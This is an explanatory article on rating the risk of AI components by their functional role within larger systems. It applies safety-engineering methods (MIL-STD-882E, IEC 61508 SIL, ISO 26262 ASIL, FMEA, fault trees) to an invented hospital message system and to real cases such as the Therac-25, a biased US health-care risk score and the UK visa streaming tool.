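# Rating the risk of an AI component by its functional role inside a larger system

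## What is being rated, and the terms needed

Risk rating places a system, or part of one, on a graded scale so that engineers and regulators know how much care it needs. Engineers have long rated the parts of weapons, chemical plants, cars and medical devices this way. Many AI models are now parts of larger systems too. They rank a list, route a case to one desk or another, or calculate a number for a person or another program to use, but they make no decisions themselves. Any harm comes later, from what that person or program does with the output.

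Safety engineers would call "How dangerous is the model?" an incomplete question, because they rate a part by its role in a particular system. The same part can be harmless in one system and lethal in another.

### One fault in two machines

The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 were radiation therapy machines that shared some of their software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a fault in that software affected each machine. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron beam on a Therac-25. She quickly corrected the mistake and started the treatment. Because of the fault, the software left its data-entry phase before it had registered all her edits. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died of the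 complications five months later. A second patient at the clinic died after the same sequence of events in April.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the fault in the Therac-20. Fuses and breakers on his machine tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it. Some of the students' unusual edits at the console set off the same bug. But the Therac-20 had independent hardware circuits that kept the beam from turning on, so the bug blew fuses and hurt nobody. Leveson recounts in *Safeware* that the manufacturer of the Therac-25 had decided not to duplicate all of that hardware and relied more on software.

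The machines differed in other ways too, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, the outcomes fairly clearly differed because one machine had protective circuits between the fault and the patient. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety belongs to the system in which software runs and "is not a quality of the software itself". The protective circuits had also kept the fault hidden, because blown fuses looked like a nuisance, so years of harmless service in the older machine were poor evidence about the safety of the newer one.

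Boeing made a similar inference about the 737 MAX-8, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). The company argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The subsystem differed in key ways in the MAX-8, nobody told the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

AI developers reuse parts far more freely than aircraft makers do. They build the same foundation models (large models trained for general use) into language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer service agents, as *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore proposes to evaluate a deployment instead of a base model, and writes a deployment as six things:

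S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

M is the model, C the pipeline that assembles its prompt and context, D the data it can reach, T its tools, A the authority people have delegated to it, and H the human oversight and incident response around it. If A changes from "may suggest" to "may carry out" while M stays fixed, the risk changes. The survey is about attackers, but the list works just as well for honest mistakes.

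The model's own qualities still matter. Kroll and colleagues treat good benchmark results as necessary for responsible design but deny that they establish safety. A benchmark score measures how often a model errs on a test, but not what happens when it errs in use. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that assessors have to take one intended use at a time for a practical reason, since nobody can assess a general model for every conceivable application. Aviation authorities already work in a similar way, certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

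### A hospital message system

Take an invented hospital whose patients write to it through an app. Four AI components handle the messages.

- The **router** reads each new message and picks a queue: urgent, routine, prescriptions or billing.
- The **ranker** orders the urgent queue, and nurses work down it from the top.
- The **calculator** suggests a dose to a clinician who is preparing a prescription, using the patient's weight, kidney function and current medicines.
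- The **agent** is a language model with access to other software. It reads the conversation and can place orders for tests and medicines in the hospital's ordering system.

It would be odd to give all four the same rating, even if the hospital built them on one language model. A ranking mistake matters little in a queue that nurses clear in ten minutes, but a mistaken order for a blood thinner that goes straight to the pharmacy is serious. The ranker would also need a different rating at a hospital where the urgent queue takes nine hours to clear, because being at the bottom of that list is dangerous.

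### The terms

A **system** includes more than its software. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) counts the hardware, software, people, data, facilities and services that together perform a function in a stated environment. In the hospital, that includes the nurses, their shift pattern and the pharmacy. Writing about the EU AI Act, the appliedAI Institute warns that drawing a system's boundary too broadly imposes strict requirements on parts that do not need them, while drawing it too narrowly leaves high-risk parts unnoticed. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that a system in a low legal class that feeds several high-risk decisions may have more effect than an isolated system in a high class. The argument rests on an analogy with prerequisite courses at a university, not on measurements, but it fits the router, because every other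 component receives only what the router sends it.

A **component** is one model, or one piece of software built on a model, inside the larger system. Its **role** is what the system uses its output for: ranking, routing, calculating, monitoring, deciding or acting.

A **hazard** is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, so a wrong output is not a hazard by itself. If the router sends a message about chest pain to billing, the hazard is that a patient with a possible heart attack is waiting in a queue that no clinician reads. A nurse who checked the billing queue every few minutes would shorten that wait without any change to the router.

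Hazards can also arise when no component has failed. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that US healthcare providers used to allocate extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers used patients' past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have exposed this fault, because it lay in the choice of stand-in.

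**Severity** is how bad the harm would be, regardless of how likely it is. The Department of Defense uses four categories, from Negligible (at worst an injury that causes no lost workdays, or a loss under $100,000) to Catastrophic (death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more). **Probability** is how likely the harmful event is, on a scale from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A further level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists, so training and warnings are never enough for this rating.

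**Risk** combines severity and probability. In the Department's matrix, a hazard that could kill is High risk if the event is Occasional, Serious if it is Remote, and Medium even if it is Improbable.

Safety schemes differ in which harms they count. *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, the International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to its main safety standard, limits safety to physical injury and damage to health, including injury caused indirectly by damage to property or the environment (IEC 2004). The Department of Defense also counts damage to equipment, financial loss and environmental damage, even when no one is hurt. Neither definition covers an unfairly rejected job application. Khlaaf's severity scale does include discriminatory harm, and an assessor who wants to rate such harm has to choose a scheme that includes it.

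A **safety function** is a function meant to prevent or limit harm. The IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Its safety function is to cut the motor and apply a brake when a cleaner lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, so that the blade stops within one second. How dependably the machine must do this is a separate requirement, which becomes stricter with the severity of the possible injury and with how often people lift the cover.

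The hospital's ranker could be part of a safety-related system even though it controls no brake and a vendor might say that it only advises. The IEC's examples of safety-related systems include a decision support tool "where erroneous results affect safety", alongside emergency shut-down systems and railway signalling. Under the same guide, such a system includes everything that a safety function needs, from sensor to final actuator, including any critical action by a human operator.

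### System risk, contribution and rigour

People use "the risk of this AI" to mean at least three things. One is the risk of the whole system, which is how likely the hospital is to treat an urgent patient too late and how severe the harm would be. Another is the component's contribution, meaning how much the ranker contributes to that risk. People also sometimes mean the rigour, which is the amount of design, testing and proof required of the ranker's developers. Most confusion about "low-risk" components comes from mixing up these meanings.

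The contribution is the hardest to pin down. It is tempting to divide the system's risk into shares, and *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually estimating AI risk, does so for datasets (D), hardware (H) and models (M):

R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

*CENTRY* presents this as a bookkeeping device for diagnosis and budgets, and warns that the parts may not be independent and that behaviour alone may not reveal their shares. For example, the Therac-25 overdoses at Tyler required both the software fault and the missing circuits. Correcting either one would have saved the patients, so each cause accounts for all of the harm, and the shares add up to 200%.

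The probability of failure in this calculation is hard to estimate for software. Engineers can measure the rates at which hardware parts wear out, but software fails systematically, as Khlaaf explains, because the cause is in the design and stays there until someone changes it. The estimate is even harder for learned models, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. The Department of Defense calls estimating the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" and instead assesses how much control the software has over the hazard.

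The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a related approach in draft guidance on AI models that supply evidence about drugs. A developer states the question and the context of use before assessing "model risk", which combines the model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use nearly the same two factors to decide how closely people should supervise a system.

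But the sources define influence differently. The summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society, defines it as the weight of the model's evidence relative to other evidence. The report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, defines it as the likelihood that an output leads to a wrong decision and an adverse outcome. The hospital's calculator could have high influence under DiMe's definition and low influence under RAPS's, if clinicians had no other evidence and its doses were nearly always right. DiMe's definition is more useful for rating a role because it does not depend on an error rate that nobody may know yet.

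The last term is rigour, or how much care or proof a component requires. A **tier** is any graded level, class or category that sets this amount. The Department of Defense clearly separates rigour from risk by using two similar-looking matrices. The first combines a hazard's severity with its probability to give its risk. The second combines severity with the software's degree of control to give an index from 1 to 5, which determines the work developers must do. The Department says this second matrix "is not an assessment of risk". For a hazard that could kill, software with autonomous control gets index 1, and its developers must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. Software that only informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident, gets index 3 for the same hazard, and its developers may leave out the analysis of design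 and code.

If the developers skip the work required for index 1, the Department has the programme record a High contribution to system risk. The programme's manager must then either pay for the missing analysis or seek formal acceptance of that risk. The High rating is a convention for cases where the risk is unknown, and does not mean that anyone has measured the risk and found it high.

The same caution applies to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 (SIL 1 to 4) and their automotive counterparts (ASIL A to D). An emergency stop at SIL 3 has to be more dependable than one at SIL 1, usually because more would go wrong without it, but it is not more dangerous. A part also has no SIL of its own. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, which reproduces IEC text, explains that a "SIL 2 component" can support safety functions up to SIL 2, but that this capability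 is not enough to achieve SIL 2 in a finished system. The strictest SIL is 4, whereas the strictest index in the military standard is 1.

### The steps of a rating

The assessor first describes the component's role, then rates the harm the whole system could do, and then weighs how much control the component has over that harm. The assessor may give some credit for human review and other safeguards. Sector rules and law are considered next, since they can impose their own tier regardless of the engineering analysis. Finally, the assessor records the rating and the reasons for it, and revisits it when the role changes. A briefing from NDIA, a US defence industry association, follows the same order for the engineering steps, starting with an identified hazard, then considering the software's degree of control, and only then setting the level of rigour.

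## Describe the component's task and trace its errors to harm

An assessor starts by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the component's role inside it. The boundary should include every person or program downstream that acts on the output, up to the point where harm happens or somebody could still prevent it. It should also include whoever supplies the input, because a component can rarely detect errors in its input. For the hospital's router, the boundary includes the app, the four queues, the staff who read them and the hours they work. It excludes the payroll system, because no routing error can affect a patient through payroll.

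A role statement lists what goes into the component, what comes out, who or what uses the output, what happens if it is wrong, late or missing, and how soon. For three of the hospital's components it might look like this:

| | Router | Ranker | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One patient's message | All messages in the urgent queue | Weight, kidney function, current medicines |
| Output | One of four queues | An order from top to bottom | A dose in milligrams |
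| User | The staff of that queue | Nurses, who start at the top | A clinician preparing a prescription |
| If wrong | An urgent message waits in the wrong queue | An urgent message waits near the bottom | The patient takes too much or too little |
| If late or missing | The message reaches nobody | Nurses see messages in order of arrival | The clinician works out the dose by hand |
| Time to harm | Minutes to hours | Hours, depending on the queue | One dose, for some medicines |

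People tend to forget the row about late or missing output, but it can change the rating. If the ranker crashes, the nurses take messages in order of arrival, as many clinics already do, whereas if the router crashes, new messages collect where no one checks them.

The statement should also give the conditions under which it holds. Khlaaf calls these the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For the ranker, the conditions would include the length of the queue, the number of nurses on shift and the languages patients write in. Khlaaf would also have the assessor state the role of any person in the loop, since a reviewer may be there to correct errors or to be accountable for them, and these are different jobs.

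### Tracing an error forwards and backwards

*CENTRY* combines severity and probability in a sum over outcomes:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is an outcome, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is how much harm it causes. The formula has no term for a wrong output, so the assessor has to trace a misrouted message to an outcome.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the component. The assessor lists the ways the component can fail and, for each, notes the immediate effect, the effect on the whole system and anything that might catch the error on the way. The router can pick the wrong queue, pick the right one too late or pick none. If it is a language model, it can also name a queue that does not exist. Suppose it sends a message about chest pain to billing. The immediate effect is that the message appears in a billing clerk's list, and the effect on the system is that no clinician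 knows about the patient. The clerk might catch the error if they read the message in time and know whom to ring.

FMEA is thorough about one part at a time, but it easily misses harms that need two things to go wrong together. A fault tree handles those better. It starts from a harmful event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Causes under an AND must all occur, while any one branch under an OR is enough. Here is a small tree for the hospital, with invented probabilities for a single message about chest pain:

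```
A patient with chest pain waits over an hour for a nurse
OR
├── AND  the router picks the wrong queue                 1 in 100
│        staff there do not pass the message on in time   1 in 5
├── AND  the ranker puts the message in the lower half    1 in 50
│        the lower half takes over an hour to reach       1 in 4
└── AND  the router is down                               1 in 1,000
         nobody notices within the hour                   1 in 2
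```

For events joined by AND, the assessor multiplies the probabilities, which gives 2, 5 and 0.5 cases per 1,000 messages. For events joined by OR, adding the probabilities is close enough when the events are rare, so about 7.5 patients in every 1,000 wait too long. Halving the router's errors would prevent one of these delays. Adding enough nurses to halve how often long queues occur would prevent 2.5, without changing any model.

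The multiplication assumes the two causes are independent, and they may not be. The messages the router misses are probably the vague ones ("a bit tight after the stairs"), and a billing clerk may not see the urgency in those either. If the clerks missed every message the router missed, the first branch would rise from 2 to 10 per 1,000 and the total would roughly double.

Khlaaf argues that neither method suits AI systems, because engineers developed both for hardware that fails at random, while models fail systematically. FMEA is also designed to find defects in individual parts, so it can't account for harm that comes from how parts interact. Khlaaf prefers to start with a whole-system method, such as the US military standard, and add techniques such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis to study the interactions.

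The objection is right about the numbers, since a ranker's error rate on last year's messages may not hold next winter. But the hospital can measure how often clerks forward messages and how long the queue gets. The tree is useful even without numbers, because it shows which safeguards could keep an error from harming a patient.

FMEA also misses hazards that arise when no component has failed, because it starts from a failure. This weakness matters more for AI. An assessor who uses FMEA should add "works as designed" to the list of failures and draw at least one tree that starts from harm to a person.

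### Ranking

A ranker typically errs by putting something important below the point where people stop reading. Suppose the hospital receives 200 urgent messages in a shift, ten of them from patients in real danger. The nurses read 20 messages an hour for seven and a half hours, so they reach number 150. The ranker puts nine of the ten in the top 20 and the tenth at number 160. The nurses read the nine within an hour, but nobody reads the tenth until the next shift.

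Most of the ranker's mistakes do little harm. Swapping numbers 5 and 15 delays one patient by half an hour, but swapping numbers 145 and 155 leaves a patient's case unread because the cut-off falls between them. An accuracy measure averaged over the whole list counts both swaps equally, so the assessor should instead measure the share of dangerous cases ranked above the cut-off, which is 90% here. The cut-off depends on staffing. With a third more nursing time, the staff would finish the list and the same ranker would leave no case unread.

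The error is also hard to detect. The nurses' records would show nine emergencies, all near the top, so the ranker would look flawless. Somebody has to read messages below the line to find the tenth. A nurse who read ten of the 50 leftover messages at random would have a one in five chance of finding it in any shift.

The best-documented real case is the model that Kroll and colleagues cite, which US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, had unusually full access to it. They obtained the scores, the inputs and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The extra care included dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places were scarce, so the health system used two cut-offs:

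- Above the 97th percentile of the score, it automatically identified patients for the programme.
- Between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.
- Below the 55th percentile, the doctor received no such prompt.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

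The model predicted cost, as its developers had trained it to, about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how sick Black patients were. An analyst who began an FMEA with "predicts the wrong cost" would have found almost nothing, whereas a fault tree that began with "a very sick patient gets no extra care" would have led to the low score and then to what the score measured.

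Doctors saw the patients' records and made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the ranking, but they changed it little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the sickest in each band 26.9%. The comparison is imperfect because enrolment also depended on administrative factors that the simulation left out. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that a human decision after the ranking makes the ranking harmless.

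Changing what the model predicted helped far more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer trained the model to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The study measured who was offered help but did not follow the patients who weren't, so it is much better evidence of how the model's errors lead to harm than of how much harm they cause.

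### Routing

A router's typical error is to send a case to a process that is too weak for it. The weaker process may have less time for each case, fewer checks or less experienced staff, so the people who receive the case are the least likely to notice that it does not belong there. Sending a case to a stronger process than it needs wastes time and money, and can put a person under suspicion for no good reason.

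From 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool". It ran each application through a series of yes/no questions and gave it a colour: green for low risk, amber for medium and red for high. The data behind the colours included nationality, according to Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, a report by the government's independent borders inspector. An officer then decided whether to issue the visa. The inspectorate's earlier report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), gives these figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017, together with the number of decisions that managers expected from each officer:

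| Colour | Applications | Refused | Expected decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 |

Officers refused red applications about 14 times as often as green ones. This could be because the tool was good at predicting which applications deserved refusal, because the colour influenced the officers, or both. The Home Office could have separated these explanations by hiding the colour from some officers and comparing their decisions with those of officers who saw it.

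Other evidence also indicates that the colour mattered. In a working day of seven and a half hours, the targets allowed about six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Some of the lowest-risk applications went to assistants with less training. Managers did not have to review decisions that agreed with the colour, except in general quality checks. More than 3,600 decisions in those two months went against it, which added to the checking work of five managers. When the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the colour as justification. One manager later told Neal's inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", though the manager was praising the system that replaced it.

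Settlement visas are a partial counterexample. In the same two months, Croydon granted 72.22% of settlement applications rated red and 62.5% of those rated amber. The daily target for settlement cases was 12 decisions, regardless of colour. Perhaps the ratings influenced decisions less when they did not determine how much time an officer had, but the inspection does not give the number of applications behind these percentages, and it may have been small.

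The tool could also go wrong in simpler ways. Staff at Croydon said that somebody once temporarily deleted a question, which turned some green applications amber and created extra work. The error was visible because it sent cases to the stricter process. If the deletion had turned amber applications green, officers would have had less time and fewer checks to notice it.

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, challenged the tool in court. They argued that it was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports. Campaigners quoted by EIN, an immigration law site, also described a feedback loop in which a high risk rating for a nationality led to more refusals, which then raised the rating.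 The Home Office withdrew the tool that August, before a hearing, so no judge ruled on whether it was unlawful. Its lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*.

### Calculating

A dose calculator's errors are hard to see because a wrong number looks much like a right one. Suppose a medicine calls for 1 mg per kilogram and the patient weighs 70 kg, or 154 pounds. If someone enters the weight in pounds, the calculator multiplies correctly but gives a dose of 154 mg, more than double the correct 70 mg. That dose may not look odd, whereas a message about chest pain stands out in a billing queue. Clinicians use the calculator to avoid doing the arithmetic themselves, but they would have to redo it to notice the error.

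A limit on the maximum dose catches only some of these errors. A 20 kg child weighs 44 pounds. If the component reads that weight as 44 kg, a drug dosed at 1 mg per kg comes out at 44 mg instead of 20 mg, and the limit would allow it because 44 mg is a normal dose for a small adult. The limit has to depend on the patient's age, or the check has to use a second source for the weight.

When another program uses the number, it doesn't get even a glance from a clinician. Khlaaf cites a fault in which "not a number", the value software produces when a calculation has no valid result, led to uncontrolled acceleration.

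A wrong number can also change which officer reviews a case. The process that replaced the streaming tool in August 2020 applied four criteria to each visit visa application, one of which was that the trip cost no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income. Applications that met at least three criteria went to a junior officer as "non-complex", and the rest went to a senior one. A £1,900 trip meets the cost criterion on an income of £20,000 but not on £18,000. If the applicant meets exactly two of the other criteria, an error in converting a foreign salary can therefore determine which officer handles the case.

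Neal found such slips in a later, partly automated version. Clerks processed 50 to 70 applications a day, typing in incomes and converting currencies by hand. One team leader had told them to leave out income from investments or from friends and family. Officers complained of a growing number of routing errors, and one had "no faith" in the result. The inspectors nevertheless judged that the tool had correctly routed 96 of the 100 applications in their sample. Of the other four, staff should have re-routed three afterwards, and one was a plain error. The officers caught some of the clerks' mistakes because they read the applications themselves. An assessor who assessed only the software would have left out the clerks, who were a main source of its errors.

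### When a component "only ranks" or "only routes"

Organisations often defend a component by saying that it only ranks or routes and somebody else decides. The German credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument about its scores before the EU's highest court, and the Home Office makes it about the current visa router. Its guidance for student visas, *Complexity application routing solution*, says the tool "is not automated decision making or machine learning". For visit visas, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, *Visas* (Malhotra, 2024), adds that neither the streaming tool nor its replacement used AI. That may well be correct, but it has little bearing on the risk, because a fixed list of questions can deprive an application of attention as effectively as a neural network can.

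A better test is to imagine two identical cases placed at opposite ends of the list or in different queues. If both get the same checks from equally capable people, soon enough that the order does not matter, the component only ranks or routes. The US health-care score fails this test because a patient just above the 97th percentile was in line for a place, while no doctor was prompted about an equally ill patient below the 55th. The streaming tool also fails, because the colour changed the time and checks a case received and sometimes the training of the person deciding it.

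The current visa router is harder to judge. In 81 of the 100 applications in Neal's sample, the inspectors found no evidence that the route had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had written that they took account of it, which staff explained as standard wording. But the route clearly affected the wait. Of the visit visa applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, officers settled within 15 working days 92% of the non-complex ones, 50% of the complex ones, and 30% of those that began as non-complex and then had to move. Complex cases naturally take longer, so the router did not cause the whole gap, but an applicant on the wrong route could lose weeks.

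Tuckett (2026) reports in *An inspection of overstayers* that the Home Office does not consider the router a decision-making tool, but replies that "the routing does affect the level of scrutiny an application receives". Between January 2024 and June 2025, the router classed 896,185 of about 4.2 million visit visa applications as complex. The effect is uneven, since 43% of student applications on the complex route had no additional checks or interview. Officers granted 69% of all student applications on that route.

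Tuckett also describes a gap that counting routing errors would not reveal. The Home Office builds the router's risk profiles mainly from asylum claims and from refusals over false statements or documents. It leaves out the risk of overstaying because it does not trust its data on overstayers. The router can therefore send someone who intends to overstay, but matches none of the profiles, down the lighter route without any part of the system failing. A useful role statement for this router would record that it sets the officer's grade, the likely checks and the probable wait, and that its profiles do not cover overstaying. An assessor could not trace any harm from a vaguer statement such as "helps to allocate work", even though it would also be accurate.

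## Rate the harm of the whole system with SIL and ASIL

After tracing how an error could reach a person, the assessor rates that harm for the whole system, and only then gives any credit for the component's modest role. Process plants, railways and machine builders use the safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508 or of standards derived from it. Carmakers use the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) of ISO 26262.

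### Equipment, control system and safety function

IEC 61508 separates the equipment that can hurt people (the equipment under control) from the control system that runs it and from the safety functions that protect people when something goes wrong. The standard defines each safety function in relation to "a specific hazardous event" (quoted in Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*).

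*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university textbook chapter, uses the example of a tank that separates gas from liquid. The tank is the equipment, and a control system adjusts its valves to keep the level and pressure steady. If an outlet valve closes unexpectedly, pressure builds up and the tank could explode. To prevent this, a separate sensor and controller perform a safety function by closing the inlet valve. A mechanical relief valve also protects the tank, but it has no SIL because the standard covers only electrical and electronic technology.

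An AI model that adjusted the valves to save energy would be part of the control system. One that detected a dangerous rise in pressure and closed the inlet would be part of a safety function, even if the two models were internally identical. The assessor first rates the equipment's risk without its safety functions, because the rating is meant to determine how much protection the equipment needs.

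### From a rate of harm to a SIL

The standard has a low-demand scale for safety functions needed less than once a year on average, such as the tank's emergency shutdown, and another scale for functions needed more often or all the time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) pairs each range of failure probability on the low-demand scale with the corresponding risk reduction, which is one divided by that probability.

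| SIL | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | Low demand: risk reduction | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

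To choose a level, the assessor divides the rate of the hazardous event without protection by the rate that the company can tolerate:

required risk reduction = unprotected rate / tolerable rate

Suppose the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once every 5 years, and the company tolerates this at most once every 10,000 years. The frequency must fall by a factor of 2,000, so a single safety function may fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 3. Lundteigen also shows how to split this reduction between two devices. A SIL 2 function that fails 1 time in 100 and another device that fails 1 time in 20 together give the same reduction, provided a fault in one does not affect the other.

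The SIL depends heavily on the tolerable rate, which is a choice. The offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates losing a main safety feature, such as an escape route, once in 10,000 years, but typically allows any single event that could cause the loss only once in 100,000 years. At the stricter rate, the same tank would need a reduction of 20,000, which is SIL 4. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and maintain, so their engineers would have to add other protection or redesign the tank.

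A safety function can have a low SIL even when the harm it guards against is severe. In another of Lundteigen's examples, existing protection already limits a tank's overpressure to once in 833 years, against a target of once in 10,000. A new function that fails 1 time in 20 brings this to once in 16,667 years, so SIL 1 is enough. An explosion would be just as bad, but the new function has to reduce the risk by less because other devices already provide most of the reduction.

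### What an ordinary control system may claim

Many AI components belong to a control system that has no SIL. The standard allows this under four conditions, which Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* reproduces from IEC text:

- The company assumes that the control system fails dangerously more than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or more than about once in 11 years.
- It shows that the real rate is no worse than the rate it has assumed.
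- It identifies every dangerous failure that it could reasonably foresee.
- It keeps the control system separate from, and independent of, all safety-related systems.

These conditions stop a company from claiming high reliability without doing the work that a SIL requires. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, counts the control system as safety-related if the company needs a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ to show that the risk is tolerable. A similar limit applies when a control system responds to a problem that started elsewhere. Lundteigen lets the company claim that the system reduces the risk by a factor of 10 at most, because a larger factor would rate it above the weakest SIL 1 function. The system gets no credit for responding to problems it caused.

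Suppose a plant replaces its tank controller with an AI model and assumes that the model will fail dangerously once every two years. If the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years, the separate shutdown function must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, which requires SIL 3. If the company could show that the model failed dangerously only about once in 11 years, the lowest rate it may assume, the factor would fall to about 880 and SIL 2 would be enough. The model has no SIL in either case, but its failure rate determines how dependable the shutdown function must be. A company that wants a cheaper shutdown function therefore has a reason to underestimate the model's failure rate, and requiring it to demonstrate that rate guards against this.

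An AI monitor that only alerts a person can also count as safety-related. HSE does not normally treat alarm systems as safety-related, but if a company claims that the alarm and its operator together fail less than 1 time in 10, the alarm and operator together need to meet SIL 1 or 2.

The hospital's ranker falls far short of these levels. In the earlier example, it left one emergency unread in a 7.5-hour shift. If that happened every shift, the rate would be 0.13 an hour, about 13,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The comparison is rough because not every unread emergency ends in injury, but it suggests that the hospital should treat the ranker as part of ordinary operations and provide the protection separately, for example by having a nurse check the bottom of the list.

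### How ISO 26262 assigns an ASIL

ISO 26262 uses classes instead of a target rate of harm. An analyst takes a hazard, such as a car braking when it should not, and places it in a driving situation. The analyst then rates three factors, which Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, reproduce from the standard:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
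|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the probability of being in the driving situation. The analyst assumes the part has failed, which helps with learned models because nobody has to guess their failure rate first. Controllability covers anyone who could avoid the harm by reacting in time, including passengers and people near the car.

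The three classes together determine the ASIL, which ranges from A (least strict) to D (strictest). "QM" means quality management, the ordinary care that a carmaker takes with any part.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
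| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

In the table, the sum of the three class numbers determines the rating. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything below 7 gives QM.

Becker and colleagues applied ASIL to a standard hydraulic braking system for the US road safety agency. They wrote 201 driving situations and rated nine hazards, one of which was losing control of the car's forward motion. In their example of this hazard, a driver brakes hard at between 40 and 100 km/h, in heavy traffic on a moderate bend, and could hit another car or a stationary object. The crash could kill (S3), such driving could easily make up more than 10% of time on the road (E4), and the driver could do little about it (C3). The class numbers add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL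 D.

In another situation, the driver swerves and brakes hard at over 100 km/h, and a malfunction keeps the stability control from activating. A crash here could also kill and would be just as hard to avoid. But drivers rarely make such manoeuvres, so the exposure is E2 and the result is only ASIL B. A hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any situation.

Analysts can disagree about controllability. For unintended acceleration in a car driving at high speed through heavy traffic, one analyst in the study chose C2 and another chose C3, though they agreed on everything else. A difference of one controllability class moves the ASIL by one level. The study recorded ASIL C and noted that the analysts had not reached consensus.

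### The rating belongs to a function or a hazard

A part has no SIL of its own, so the tables in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, set their targets "for a safety function".
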